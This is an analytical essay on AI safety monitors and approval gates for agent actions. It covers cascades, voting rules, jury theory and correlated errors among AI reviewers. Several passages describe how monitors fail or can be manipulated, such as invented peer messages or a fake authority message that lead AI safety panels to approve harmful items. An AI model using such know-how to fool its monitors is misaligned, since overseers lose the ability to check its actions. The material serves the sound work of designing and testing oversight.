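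False blocks are unlikely to be independent. A classifier that wrongly blocks a command once will probably block it again when the agent retries, so false blocks should cluster in fewer tasks than the table suggests. According to Anthropic, about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block. That figure includes correct blocks and doesn't account for the number of actions per session, so it doesn't show how much false blocks cluster.

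A designer who sets a monitor's alarm threshold by its false-alarm rate over whole tasks doesn't need to assume that errors at different steps are independent, or know how they are related. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false-alarm risk this way, as the probability that a monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. But each task then counts as only one observation, so testing requires many more actions.

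### Which cases to escalate

The cost of a confirm cascade depends largely on the share of cases that a cheap stage sends on for further review. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cascade that screens conversations for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The screening model costs about a third as much to run as the stronger model that makes the final decision. It flags nearly all attacks in the developers' own test data and about 10% of traffic overall. The developers could accept this many flags because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal. They set the stronger model's threshold so that, on its own, it would flag 0.1% of a collection of real conversations.

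If screening a conversation takes 1 unit of compute, the stronger model takes 3, but it reviews only a tenth of conversations and so adds an average of 0.3. The total is 1.3 units per conversation, compared with 3 for using the stronger model on everything. The screen accounts for 77% of the total, as the paper also reports, so reducing the screen's compute would now save more than reducing the final reviewer's by the same proportion.

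A stage that takes little compute can also decide both the clearly safe and the clearly harmful cases. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. The probe has two thresholds, and only cases that score between them go to a language model, which takes more compute to run. Moving the thresholds apart sends more cases to the language model. This design saves more compute than a pure confirm cascade, but the probe can cause false alarms that no later stage corrects.

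Escalating more cases does not always improve the verdicts much. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) varied the margin within which a lightweight classifier passes a case on. Tripling the margin, which should in principle reduce misses, changed the F1 score, a combined measure of both kinds of error, by only a few thousandths in four of five test datasets. In the fifth, on toxic language, the classifier's threshold was 0.15 instead of near 0.5, and the wider margin sent most cases to the slowest stage, raising the average delay from 59 to 75 milliseconds.

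The first stage of a confirm cascade needs the most care with approvals, because no later stage can catch its mistaken approvals. *HydroJEV* (2026), a system that looks for cyber-attacks and faults in water networks, lets its fast screen settle a case only by judging it harmless. In one version, a separate rule-based check must also agree, and a language model reviews everything else. If the screen fails to run, the case also goes to review.

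The same precaution would help in the worked example. Suppose two independent screens, each with stage one's error rates, must both clear an action before it can skip stage two. The share of harmful actions that never reach stage two falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the total miss rate falls from 14.5% to 10.2%. False alarms rise from 0.5% to 0.95%, and stage two has to review nearly twice as many actions. Adding more screens cannot bring the total miss rate below 10%, because stage two alone misses 10% of the harmful actions it reviews.

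### Verification with a fixed limit on false rejections

Minimising total loss requires a figure for how much worse a harmful action is than a false alarm, and people often cannot agree on one. They may find it easier to set a limit on one type of error and then reduce the other as far as possible. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI-written mathematical proofs. Valid proofs of hard results are rare and human experts have little time, so the verifier should reject as many invalid proofs as it can without rejecting more than, say, 5% of the valid ones. Limiting false alarms, meaning rejections of valid proofs, suits this setting because experts still check every proof that passes. Where approval leads directly to an irreversible action, it may make more sense to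 limit misses and minimise false alarms.

Nie and colleagues found that asking a model for more votes on a whole proof soon stopped helping. More votes give a better estimate of how often the model would reject a proof, but they don't make the model better at telling valid proofs from invalid ones. Their own system separates finding possible errors from checking them. A proposer looks for errors in the whole proof, then in its parts, then in smaller parts of those. For each possible error, a validator judges repeatedly whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The system rejects the proof if the share of judgements that confirm any one error reaches a threshold.

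This combines the two kinds of cascade. A single confirmed error is enough to reject a proof, so every additional suspicion is another chance of a false alarm. But a suspicion counts only if the validator confirms it. The validator removes many of those false alarms and may also dismiss some real errors.

With gpt-oss-120b, a model chosen because it was too weak to solve many of the problems reliably, the share of invalid proofs that passed under a 5% limit was as follows:

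| Test set | 16 votes on the whole proof | Proposer and validator | With a specially trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 61.6% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 30.8% | 15.3% | 16.8% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 64.1% | 42.0% | 37.7% |

If one proof in 20 were valid, then based on the Putnam100 figures, experts would have to read about 13 proofs for each valid one with voting, and about 7 with the untrained validator. The new system used more computation than 16 votes, but it still did better on the research problems when Nie and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation.

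A stricter limit on false rejections can make a verifier useless. When Nie and colleagues allowed none on Putnam100, the untrained system rejected no invalid proofs, because at least one valid proof scored as badly as the worst invalid ones. The trained system still rejected 85.8% of the invalid proofs.

These results somewhat overstate how well a working gate would perform. Nie and colleagues set each threshold using the same valid proofs they used to measure the false-rejection rate, so the rate was guaranteed to stay within the limit. A working gate has to take its threshold from earlier cases, and its false-rejection rate on new cases may exceed the limit.

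## Unanimity, majority and any-approver rules

A system can have all its reviewers judge an action and then count their approvals, instead of passing the action from one reviewer to the next. Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, an action goes ahead if at least *k* of the *n* reviewers approve it. Unanimity is the case *k* = *n*, and it gives the same verdicts as gates in series. With *k* = 1, any reviewer can approve the action alone, as in Sah and Stiglitz's parallel arrangement. A majority rule lies between the two.

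If each of *n* reviewers independently approves an action with probability *p*, the chance that exactly *j* approve it is C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* reviewers out of *n*. If the action needs at least *k* approvals, the chance that it goes ahead is the sum of these chances from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*. With three reviewers, that chance is *p*³ under unanimity, *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) under majority rule, and 1 − (1 − *p*)³ if one approval is enough.

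Each reviewer in the thousand-action example approves 95% of acceptable actions and 20% of harmful ones. Three of them would divide the thousand actions like this:

| Approvals | Harmful actions | Acceptable actions | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.16 | 840.2 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 1.92 | 132.7 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 7.68 | 7.0 | 52% |
| 0 | 10.24 | 0.1 | 99% |

A voting rule decides how far down this table an action may be and still go ahead:

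| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Harmful actions that go ahead | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 5% | 4 | 49 |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 14.3% | 0.16 | 140 |
| Two of three must approve | 10.4% | 0.7% | 2.1 | 7 |
| Any one may approve | 48.8% | 0.01% | 9.8 | 0.1 |

Majority rule is the only one of the three that makes a panel less likely than a single reviewer both to approve a bad proposal and to reject a good one, because at least two reviewers have to make the same mistake.

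The improvement requires extra reviews. For the thousand actions, majority rule takes about 2,100 reviews if the system asks for a third opinion only when the first two reviewers disagree. Unanimity takes about 2,820 if the system stops at the first rejection, and the any-approver rule takes about 1,080 if it stops at the first approval. Asking all three reviewers at once always takes 3,000 reviews but saves time.

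### When a majority helps

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about majority voting. If voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each is right less than half the time, a majority is right less often than a single voter, and adding voters lowers its chance further.

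The theorem applies separately to misses and false alarms. If each reviewer independently misses 20% of harmful actions, a majority vote misses 10.4% with three reviewers, 5.8% with five and 1.2% with eleven. But auto mode's reviewer missed about 70% of the harmful actions it examined in Ji and colleagues' ambiguous cases. A majority vote among three independent reviewers like it would miss about 79%, while the false-alarm rate would fall from about 32% to 24%. Majority voting makes a panel more likely than a single member to give whichever verdict its members already give more often on that kind of action.

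Even when majority rule reduces both kinds of error, another rule may be better if one kind is much worse than the other. Majority and unanimity rules give different results only for actions with exactly two approvals. In the example, these include 1.92 harmful actions and 132.7 acceptable ones, so unanimity is better if allowing a harmful action is more than 69 times as bad as blocking an acceptable one.

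The same reasoning works for any panel. With *b*, *m*, *f*, *H* and *C* as before, the system should block actions with exactly *k* approvals if

*b m*ᵏ(1 − *m*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ*H* > (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)ᵏ*f*ⁿ⁻ᵏ*C*.

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz work out how many reviewers should have to approve a project. They compare the total loss if every bad project went ahead with the total gain if every good one did, and the rate at which reviewers approve bad projects with the rate at which they reject good ones. If the loss is larger than the gain and wrong approvals are more frequent than wrong rejections, the best rule requires at least a majority. If both comparisons are reversed, it requires at most a majority. If the loss equals the gain and the two error rates are equal, a simple majority is best.

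The reviewers in the example are more likely to miss a harmful action than to block a harmless one, so the result implies that approval should require at least a majority whenever a harmful action is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Below 49, the two comparisons support opposite conclusions, and the designer has to calculate the best rule for the particular panel.

Sah and Stiglitz also show that the best number of approvals to require rises as proposals get worse. It also rises with the size of the panel, but by less than one approval for each added reviewer, and by about one for every two added reviewers when the two error rates are equal. A company that insists on unanimity as its panel grows therefore moves further from the best rule, unless harmful actions would do so much damage that it needs every vote.

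### When reviewers take one another into account

So far, each reviewer has voted on its own judgement. Sah and Stiglitz find that committee members would not gain by voting strategically, provided that each is more likely than not to approve a good project and to reject a bad one. But they compare only following one's own information with voting against it, and do not consider a member who approves every project regardless of that information.

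Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer allowed for such members in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), a paper about juries that need a unanimous vote to convict. If the jury is treated as an approval gate, a vote to convict is an approval, convicting an innocent defendant is a miss, and acquitting a guilty one is a false alarm.

Suppose that three reviewers must all approve an action before it can go ahead. Each judges correctly 70% of the time, harmful and acceptable actions are equally common, and both kinds of error are equally bad. If one reviewer has doubts about an action, her vote matters only if both of the others approve it, so she should decide as if they have. If they vote honestly, their two favourable judgements outweigh her unfavourable one, and the action is 70% likely to be acceptable. She therefore does better to approve it despite her doubts.

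If all three reviewers always reasoned this way, they would approve everything. Their approvals would then contain no information, and each reviewer would do better to act on her doubts after all. The stable outcome is for a doubtful reviewer to approve some of the time. Let *s* be the share of her doubts that she ignores. She then approves acceptable actions with probability 0.7 + 0.3*s* and harmful ones with probability 0.3 + 0.7*s*. With *n* reviewers, a doubtful one has no reason to prefer either vote when

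0.3(0.7 + 0.3*s*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.7(0.3 + 0.7*s*)ⁿ⁻¹.

Solving this for *s* gives the following error rates under unanimity:

| Panel | Doubts ignored | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 reviewers, honest votes | 0% | 2.7% | 66% |
| 3 reviewers, strategic votes | 31% | 14% | 50% |
| 6 reviewers, honest votes | 0% | 0.1% | 88% |
| 6 reviewers, strategic votes | 65% | 19% | 48% |
| Strategic votes, as the panel grows without limit | nearly all | 23% | 47% |

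When reviewers vote strategically under a unanimity rule, adding more of them increases misses, the error unanimity is meant to prevent, and barely reduces false alarms. Three reviewers who vote honestly under majority rule make each type of error 21.6% of the time, and both error rates approach zero as the panel grows.

Ignoring some doubts is a reasonable response to a rule that is too strict. Doing so cuts the sum of the two error rates from 68% to 64% with three reviewers, and from 88% to 67% with six. Whether it is reasonable also depends on how the reviewers weigh the two errors. In the thousand-action example, an action that two of three reviewers approve is harmful only 1.4% of the time, so a lone doubter should still block it if a harmful action is more than 69 times as bad as a false alarm. With six reviewers, a harmful action would have to be about 7,400 times as bad to justify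 blocking an action that five of them approve.

### Tests and replies

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the theory in a laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Each subject had private information about which of two answers was right, one of which stood for conviction, and the group then voted. They varied the size of the group (three or six), the rule (majority or unanimity) and whether subjects could talk before voting.

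Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted to convict even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. But the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

For the groups that could not talk, Guarnaschelli and colleagues explain both results with a model in which people sometimes make mistakes, and make more of them when the mistakes lower their expected payoff less. Under unanimity, one stray vote to acquit prevents a conviction, so small departures from the theory have large effects. In the six-reviewer example, each strategic reviewer approves a harmful action 76% of the time, and all six approve it 19% of the time. If each approved it 65% of the time instead, all six would approve it 7.5% of the time. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*,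 which tested larger juries and a stricter standard of reasonable doubt, adds to the evidence that people vote strategically less often than the theory predicts.

Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, objected that the theory leaves out two features of real juries, one of which is the mistrial. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, a single vote to acquit frees the defendant, but in an American criminal trial a divided jury normally leads to a mistrial, and prosecutors can try the case again.

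The possibility of a mistrial gives jurors more reason to vote honestly. If all the others vote to acquit, a juror who votes to convict despite her doubts causes a mistrial and may prevent a correct acquittal. Voting to acquit is also less risky, because a guilty defendant may still face a second trial.

The other missing feature is communication. Jurors who want the same outcome can share their beliefs before voting, so they do not have to guess what the others know. Coughlan finds general conditions under which honest voting is stable, either with mistrials or with limited communication. Under those conditions, unanimity leads to fewer wrong verdicts than other rules. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen cautions that his model is abstract, does not describe how people reason and leaves out deliberation.

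A pipeline can imitate a mistrial by sending split verdicts to a person. In the thousand-action example, three reviewers would unanimously approve about 840 actions, of which 0.16 on average would be harmful, and unanimously reject about 10, nearly all of them harmful. The person would judge the other 149, about 10 of them harmful. This works only if the person can distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones better than the reviewers could, and has time to review them all.

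Strategic voting should not arise in an AI reviewer that has no information about the others, and neither should the relaxed standards of reviewers in series. Such a reviewer's votes are honest in the theory's sense, so unanimity keeps both its low miss rate and its high false-alarm rate.

Training could produce the same effect without any strategic reasoning. Suppose a developer trains one reviewer to improve the decisions of a panel that requires unanimous approval. That reviewer's vote changes the result only when all the others approve, so only those cases affect its training. Because few of the actions the others approve are harmful, the training would tend to make the reviewer more lenient. If the developer later used it alone, it would miss more harmful actions than a reviewer trained on the accuracy of its own verdicts.

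### Panels of reviewers that approve too much

Three studies of AI review panels show how far the panels depart from the arithmetic for independent errors. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested unanimity on queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. Fifteen open models each wrote queries for 82 requests about an online shop. A query counted as correct only if its results matched those of a human-written query on each of ten databases with different contents.

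The six models that wrote the most accurate queries then reviewed all 492 queries from the group, without seeing the test results. Ullah and Serwadda formed every possible panel of one to six of these models, 63 in all, and counted a query as approved only if every member marked it correct.

Each panel's score was the share of correct queries it approved minus the share of incorrect ones it approved. A perfect reviewer would score 1, and one that approved at random would score 0. The best single reviewers scored just under 0.4. Some single reviewers approved nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones.

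The best panels of two or three did slightly better, still approving nearly all correct queries and somewhat less than 60% of incorrect ones. If two reviewers each missed 60% of the incorrect queries and their errors were independent, together they would miss only 36%, and three would miss 22%. The small improvement suggests that the models approved many of the same incorrect queries. Panels of four or five had low miss rates but also approved fewer correct queries, and the panel of six continued this trend.

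The choice of reviewers also mattered. CodeGemma 7B was among the best at writing queries but the weakest single reviewer, so choosing reviewers by how well they write queries can select poor ones. CodeLlama 34B was no better than chance at judging its own queries, whereas panels that included a strong model often judged that model's queries well. These comparisons rest on few incorrect queries, because five of the six models answered almost every request correctly.

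Ullah and Serwadda recommend small unanimous panels of strong models because they consider accepting a wrong query worse than sending a correct one to a person. They did not test a majority rule, so their results cannot show that unanimity is better than the alternatives.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared these rules in *Beyond Consensus*. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece was valid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

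Most of the reviewers approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Condorcet's theorem predicts that a majority vote of such reviewers will do badly at catching invalid feedback, because each of them misses it more than half the time, and the majority vote caught 19.2% of it.

Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least a set number of reviewers call it invalid. The best threshold was 4 of 14 reviewers, which caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. If all 14 reviewers vote, this rule is the same as requiring 11 approvals, so it lies between a majority and unanimity.

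The veto still missed more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reviewers, caught 53.5% on its own but passed only 83.8% of the valid feedback. For every 1,000 pieces of feedback, Gemini alone would let through about 17 fewer invalid pieces than the 14-model veto and reject about 108 more valid ones. Gemini alone would therefore be better if letting through one invalid piece were more than about 6.4 times as bad as rejecting one valid piece.

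The reviewers' errors were not independent. If each had independently rejected 4% of the valid feedback, four or more of the 14 would have rejected the same piece less than 1% of the time, but the veto rejected 4.5% of valid pieces. The overlap in their judgments also helped the majority rule catch invalid feedback. If each reviewer had independently caught 25% of it, a majority would have rejected less than 4%, but the real panel caught 19.2%.

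Missing votes also made a large difference. About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or did not match the feedback they were meant to judge, and these counted as rejections under the majority rule but not under the veto. Jain and colleagues used each rule to estimate what share of a model's feedback was valid. The majority rule's largest error fell from 14.8 percentage points to 4.8 after they repaired most of the missing verdicts. The veto rule's estimates hardly changed, and its largest error after the repair was 2.8 points. These errors are in the estimated overall share, so a rule can have a small error and still pass most of the invalid items.

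Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 4 approvals using the same labelled feedback they tested it on, so the rule may do slightly worse on new cases. The right threshold also depends on the reviewers, since a panel whose members reject too often would need to require fewer approvals.

### When every reviewer reads the same message

In Coughlan's argument, communication helps because the jurors share honest information. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested what happens to AI reviewers when the shared information is false. Their panel had six open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models judged the safety of 200 items from each of six datasets, and the panel flagged an item if at least four models judged it unsafe.

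Each model first judged an item alone, then judged it again after reading a message with six lines, each from an invented peer. In the main condition, all six peers gave the wrong answer, calling benign items unsafe and harmful items safe. In the control condition, all six said they abstained. The models never saw one another's real votes.

When asked for the best way to gut a fish, all six models called the question safe on their own. All six called it unsafe after reading that the peers thought so. Across the six datasets, the results for benign items were:

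| | False alarms, average model | False alarms, panel |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| After peers abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| After peers gave the wrong answer | 87.5% | 100% |

The majority vote reduced false alarms in the first two rows and increased them in the third. Condorcet's theorem predicts this increase when most members are usually wrong. The misleading message had raised the models' individual error rates before the vote. Using each model's false-alarm rate and assuming independent errors, Hu and Qu calculated that the panel should flag practically every benign item after the message, and it did.

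In the control condition, a second look after a discussion in which peers expressed no opinion was enough to double the panel's false alarms, from 21.6% to 43.0%. Comparing this 43.0% with the 100% reached after the misleading message isolates the message's effect, but the baseline for a panel that judged each item without discussion is 21.6%.

Misses changed much less. After the peers called harmful items safe, the average model's miss rate rose from 8.2% to 22.1%, but the panel's rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. The models switched from safe to unsafe 75.3% of the time when the message called the item unsafe, but from unsafe to safe only 16.8% of the time when the message called it safe. Part of this gap may exist because the two rates come from different mixtures of items and models, but Hu and Qu found the gap in each of the three datasets where they measured it.

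The models did not reliably resist approving harmful items. In another test, they received a single message, supposedly from a senior authority, that described harmful items as safe. Qwen2.5-7B then reversed 99.4% of its correct verdicts and Llama-3.1-8B reversed 75.8%. Two other models reversed about a third each, and the remaining two reversed none. If all four susceptible models reversed their verdicts on the same item, only two votes to flag it would remain and the panel would approve it.

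Changing the voting rule would not have solved the problem. After the misleading message, the average model called 12.5% of the benign items safe, which is an average of 0.75 safe votes per item across six models. No benign item had more than two safe votes, since the panel flagged them all. If one safe vote had been enough for approval, between 37.5% and 75% of the benign items would have passed. By the same kind of calculation, at least half of the harmful items would have passed too.

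Hu and Qu also ran the test on four proprietary OpenAI models, with about 40 benign items for each model and dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed every correct verdict on benign items, and GPT-4o mini changed between 78% and 95% of them, depending on the dataset. GPT-4.1 mini changed between 8% and 20%, but the newer GPT-5.4 mini changed between 12% and 58%, so newer models are not necessarily harder to mislead. These are all small or old models, and larger current ones may behave differently.

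In the one model with enough cases to measure, telling the misled model to think independently undid only 44% of the changes. Collecting each reviewer's verdict before it reads anything from the others is more dependable. This gives up the benefit of discussion, but a designer can keep some of it by recording the independent votes, then letting the reviewers discuss and checking how many votes change.

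### Matching the rule to the costs

For three independent reviewers like those in the thousand-action example, the best rule depends on how many times as bad a harmful action is as a false alarm, and on how common harmful actions are:

| Share of proposals that are harmful | Any reviewer may approve | Majority | Unanimity | Block even if all approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.07 | 0.07 to 5.6 | 5.6 to 430 | above 430 |
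| 2% | below 0.9 | 0.9 to 69 | 69 to 5,250 | above 5,250 |
| 0.2% | below 9 | 9 to 700 | 700 to 53,500 | above 53,500 |

The any-approver rule suits decisions where a mistaken approval does little harm and a mistaken rejection loses something valuable, such as choosing which ideas to try in an isolated test environment. A majority suits most routine work, where both errors matter but neither is disastrous. Unanimity suits actions such as deleting a production database, where one mistaken approval can do more harm than many delays. If the potential harm is so great that even three approvals from the current reviewers are not enough evidence, the designer needs better reviewers, more of them or a ban on that kind of action.

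The thresholds would be different if the reviewers shared errors. If all three always gave the same verdict, every rule would produce the same result as one reviewer. A company with enough past cases whose outcomes are known can choose a rule without assuming that the reviewers err independently. It can run the whole panel on those cases, count the harmful and acceptable actions at each number of approvals, and block the groups in which approval would do more harm than the acceptable work is worth. It should then check the rule on cases it did not use to choose it.

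## Reviewers that share a base model

A company that wants a second reviewer can run another copy of the model it already uses. Two copies with the same instructions should accept the same proposals, so the winset is the same with one copy as with two or ten. In Tsebelis's theory, the first copy would absorb the second, which would become what he calls a "mute" veto player.

Separate instructions do not necessarily prevent absorption. Suppose one reviewer blocks any change that affects more than 100 shops, and a second copy, with looser instructions, blocks any that affects more than 500. The second approves everything the first approves, so the first absorbs it. If the company started with the loose reviewer and added the strict one, the pipeline would block more, but only because the company had tightened its rule, which it could have done by rewriting the loose reviewer's instructions.

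The argument fails for language models because Tsebelis's veto players never misjudge a proposal, whereas two copies of a model can misjudge different ones. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so two runs on the same input can end in different verdicts. The copies may also have prompts that express the same standard in different words, or one may see the user's original request while the other sees only the command. If every reviewer must approve, any disagreement between the copies blocks the action, even though they have the same preferences. How much a second copy adds therefore depends on how often it errs on the same cases as the first.

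### Partly shared errors

Take *n* reviewers like the one in the thousand-action example, each of which misses 20% of harmful actions and blocks 5% of acceptable ones. On any given action, let them all share a single judgement with probability *s*, as if one had decided for the rest. Otherwise, they err independently. If all of them must approve, then

miss rate = *s m* + (1 − *s*)*m*ⁿ

false-alarm rate = *s f* + (1 − *s*)[1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ].

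Reviewers may share more of one error than of the other, so *s* can differ between the two lines. With three reviewers, and *s* set at 0.9 for shared errors and 0 for independent ones, the results are:

| | Misses | False alarms | Harmful actions that go ahead | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 5% | 4 | 49 |
| Three: all errors independent | 0.8% | 14.3% | 0.16 | 140 |
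| Three: shared misses, independent false alarms | 18.1% | 14.3% | 3.6 | 140 |
| Three: independent misses, shared false alarms | 0.8% | 5.9% | 0.16 | 58 |
| Three: all errors shared | 18.1% | 5.9% | 3.6 | 58 |

If the reviewers' misses are shared and their false alarms are independent, the two extra reviewers stop 0.4 more harmful actions per thousand proposals and block 91 more acceptable ones. Adding them is worthwhile only if a harmful action is at least 236 times as bad as a false alarm. If the misses are independent and the false alarms are shared, the extra reviewers stop 3.8 more harmful actions and block 9 more acceptable ones, so the threshold falls to 2.4 times.

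When the reviewers share both errors equally, the threshold is about 24, the same as when they share neither. Sharing then shrinks the benefit and the harm of the extra reviewers by the same factor, here ten. At *s* = 1 the extra reviewers are copies and have no effect, as expected from absorption. The trade-off gets worse only if the reviewers share more of their misses than of their false alarms.

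Reviewers that share a base model could have misses that overlap more than their false alarms, or the reverse. If the model does not know that a certain command is dangerous, every copy will miss it, while false alarms may come from chance variation in how suspicious a harmless command looks to each copy. But if the model has misunderstood a rule, every copy will block the same harmless commands every time, and may overlook harmful ones only occasionally.

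### Which errors reviewers share

Copies of one model seem to share most of their false alarms. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had language models judge hardware-design modules, half correct and half buggy, and confirmed every label by simulation. Three commercial models judged each module five times, at a setting that makes the output vary, and gave the same verdict all five times on 93–94% of the modules. Requiring five approvals instead of one would therefore have changed at most about 7% of the decisions.

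Accurate reviewers agree on the right answer, so identical verdicts alone do not show that copies share errors. But a majority vote would have removed many of the errors if they had been independent, and it left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. Most errors in this benchmark were rejections of correct modules, so the result is stronger evidence about false alarms than about misses. Jin and Chen found recurring reasons for such rejections, including a requirement nobody had stated and a crash that could not happen. A second copy of the same model may well reject a module for the same mistaken reason.

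Copies of a model also seem to miss many of the same errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. One review by the same model in a fresh session found 56 of them. A second review raised the total only to 64, but it would have reached at least 74 if the two reviews had missed errors independently. Song could not check the records of these same-model reviews against the model's raw output, and an automated matcher decided which planted errors each review had found.

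Different models also share errors, though less completely. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested gates on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which a gate should have blocked. Two language-model reviewers each missed 10.5% of those 560. Both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors had been independent. This corresponds to an *s* of about 0.43 in the model above.

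Yang converts such results into a number of independent gates by calculating how many gates with the same average miss rate would let the same share through. For this pair, the number is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. Yang estimates that between 32% and 62% of the overlap, depending on the method, exists because some actions are hard for any reviewer to judge. For those actions, replacing one model with another will not help much, but better evidence about the action might.

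False alarms overlap between different safeguards as well. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that 60% of a set of benign prompts were refused by at least one of seven jailbreak defences. The figure would have been 81% if their refusals had been independent and 39% if they had overlapped completely. But when the seven ran as a single stack, they refused 83% of the prompts, because they interfered with one another.

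In Jain and colleagues' panel of 14 reviewers, described in the previous section, misses and false alarms both overlapped more than chance would predict. None of these studies found reviewers that shared nearly all their misses but had independent false alarms. Three copies of one model are probably closest to the last row of the table, where extra gates do little good or harm. This is a guess from separate experiments, none of which measured both overlaps for copies of one model at an approval gate. A designer can measure both by running the copies on past actions whose outcomes are known.

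### The effective number of reviewers

Survey statisticians have a similar problem. Five members of one household tend to resemble one another, so interviewing them yields less information than interviewing five strangers. A formula from Leslie Kish's *Survey Sampling* (1965) gives the number of independent respondents who would be equally informative. Researchers now apply it to AI reviewers:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

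where *k* is the number of reviewers and φ is the mean correlation between their errors. For two reviewers that each err with probability *e*, φ is the chance that both err minus *e*², divided by *e*(1 − *e*). It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the reviewers always err together. In the model above, φ is equal to *s*.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each reviewer's error has variance *v*, the average of *k* independent errors has variance *v*/*k*. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (*k* − 1)φ, because each reviewer's error now tends to move with the other *k* − 1. The effective number is the size of an independent panel with the same variance. As a panel grows, its effective number approaches 1/φ and can never exceed it:

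| Mean correlation φ | 3 reviewers | 9 reviewers | Limit for any panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation among nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The mean correlation was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

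A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli calculated that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

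Kohli then tried to make the judges' errors less alike. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and making the output more random left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. The effective number was 2.35 and 2.48 on two other sets of language questions, and 1.99 when the judges chose the better of two answers.

Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 judges. The tasks were also simpler than reviewing an agent's actions, and several of the models are now old.

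Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found somewhat more independence among weaker judges. They made ten judges by running five small open-weight models with two prompt styles each, and asked each judge which of two answers was better. On 1,133 pairs of answers, the mean correlation between judges was 0.206, and the ten were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

This panel also tests whether a new prompt can make a copy independent. On the main dataset, two judges that used the same model with different prompts had slightly less correlated errors than judges that used different models. On a second dataset, their errors were more correlated, by 0.19. So a new prompt sometimes makes copies as independent as a new model does, but not reliably. Hossain and colleagues also compared two versions of one model that differed only in the random seed used for their extra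 training. Adding the second version raised the effective number by only 0.11.

Lower correlation between judges' errors doesn't by itself make a panel more accurate. On 400 of the pairs, the ten judges were right only 63% of the time on average, and a judge that guesses will make errors that are uncorrelated with the others'. On the same pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.41 independent judges. Adding the five open-weight models, with one prompt each, to a group of six stronger ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83. But the majority vote of that mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the panel of three.

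The effective number can rise while a panel gets worse, because an average over all pairs of judges can hide a group that fails together. In a controlled test, Hossain and colleagues changed the reference labels on up to 20% of the cases, choosing cases in which a subgroup of judges would then all be wrong. The majority vote became less reliable, but the panel's apparent effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

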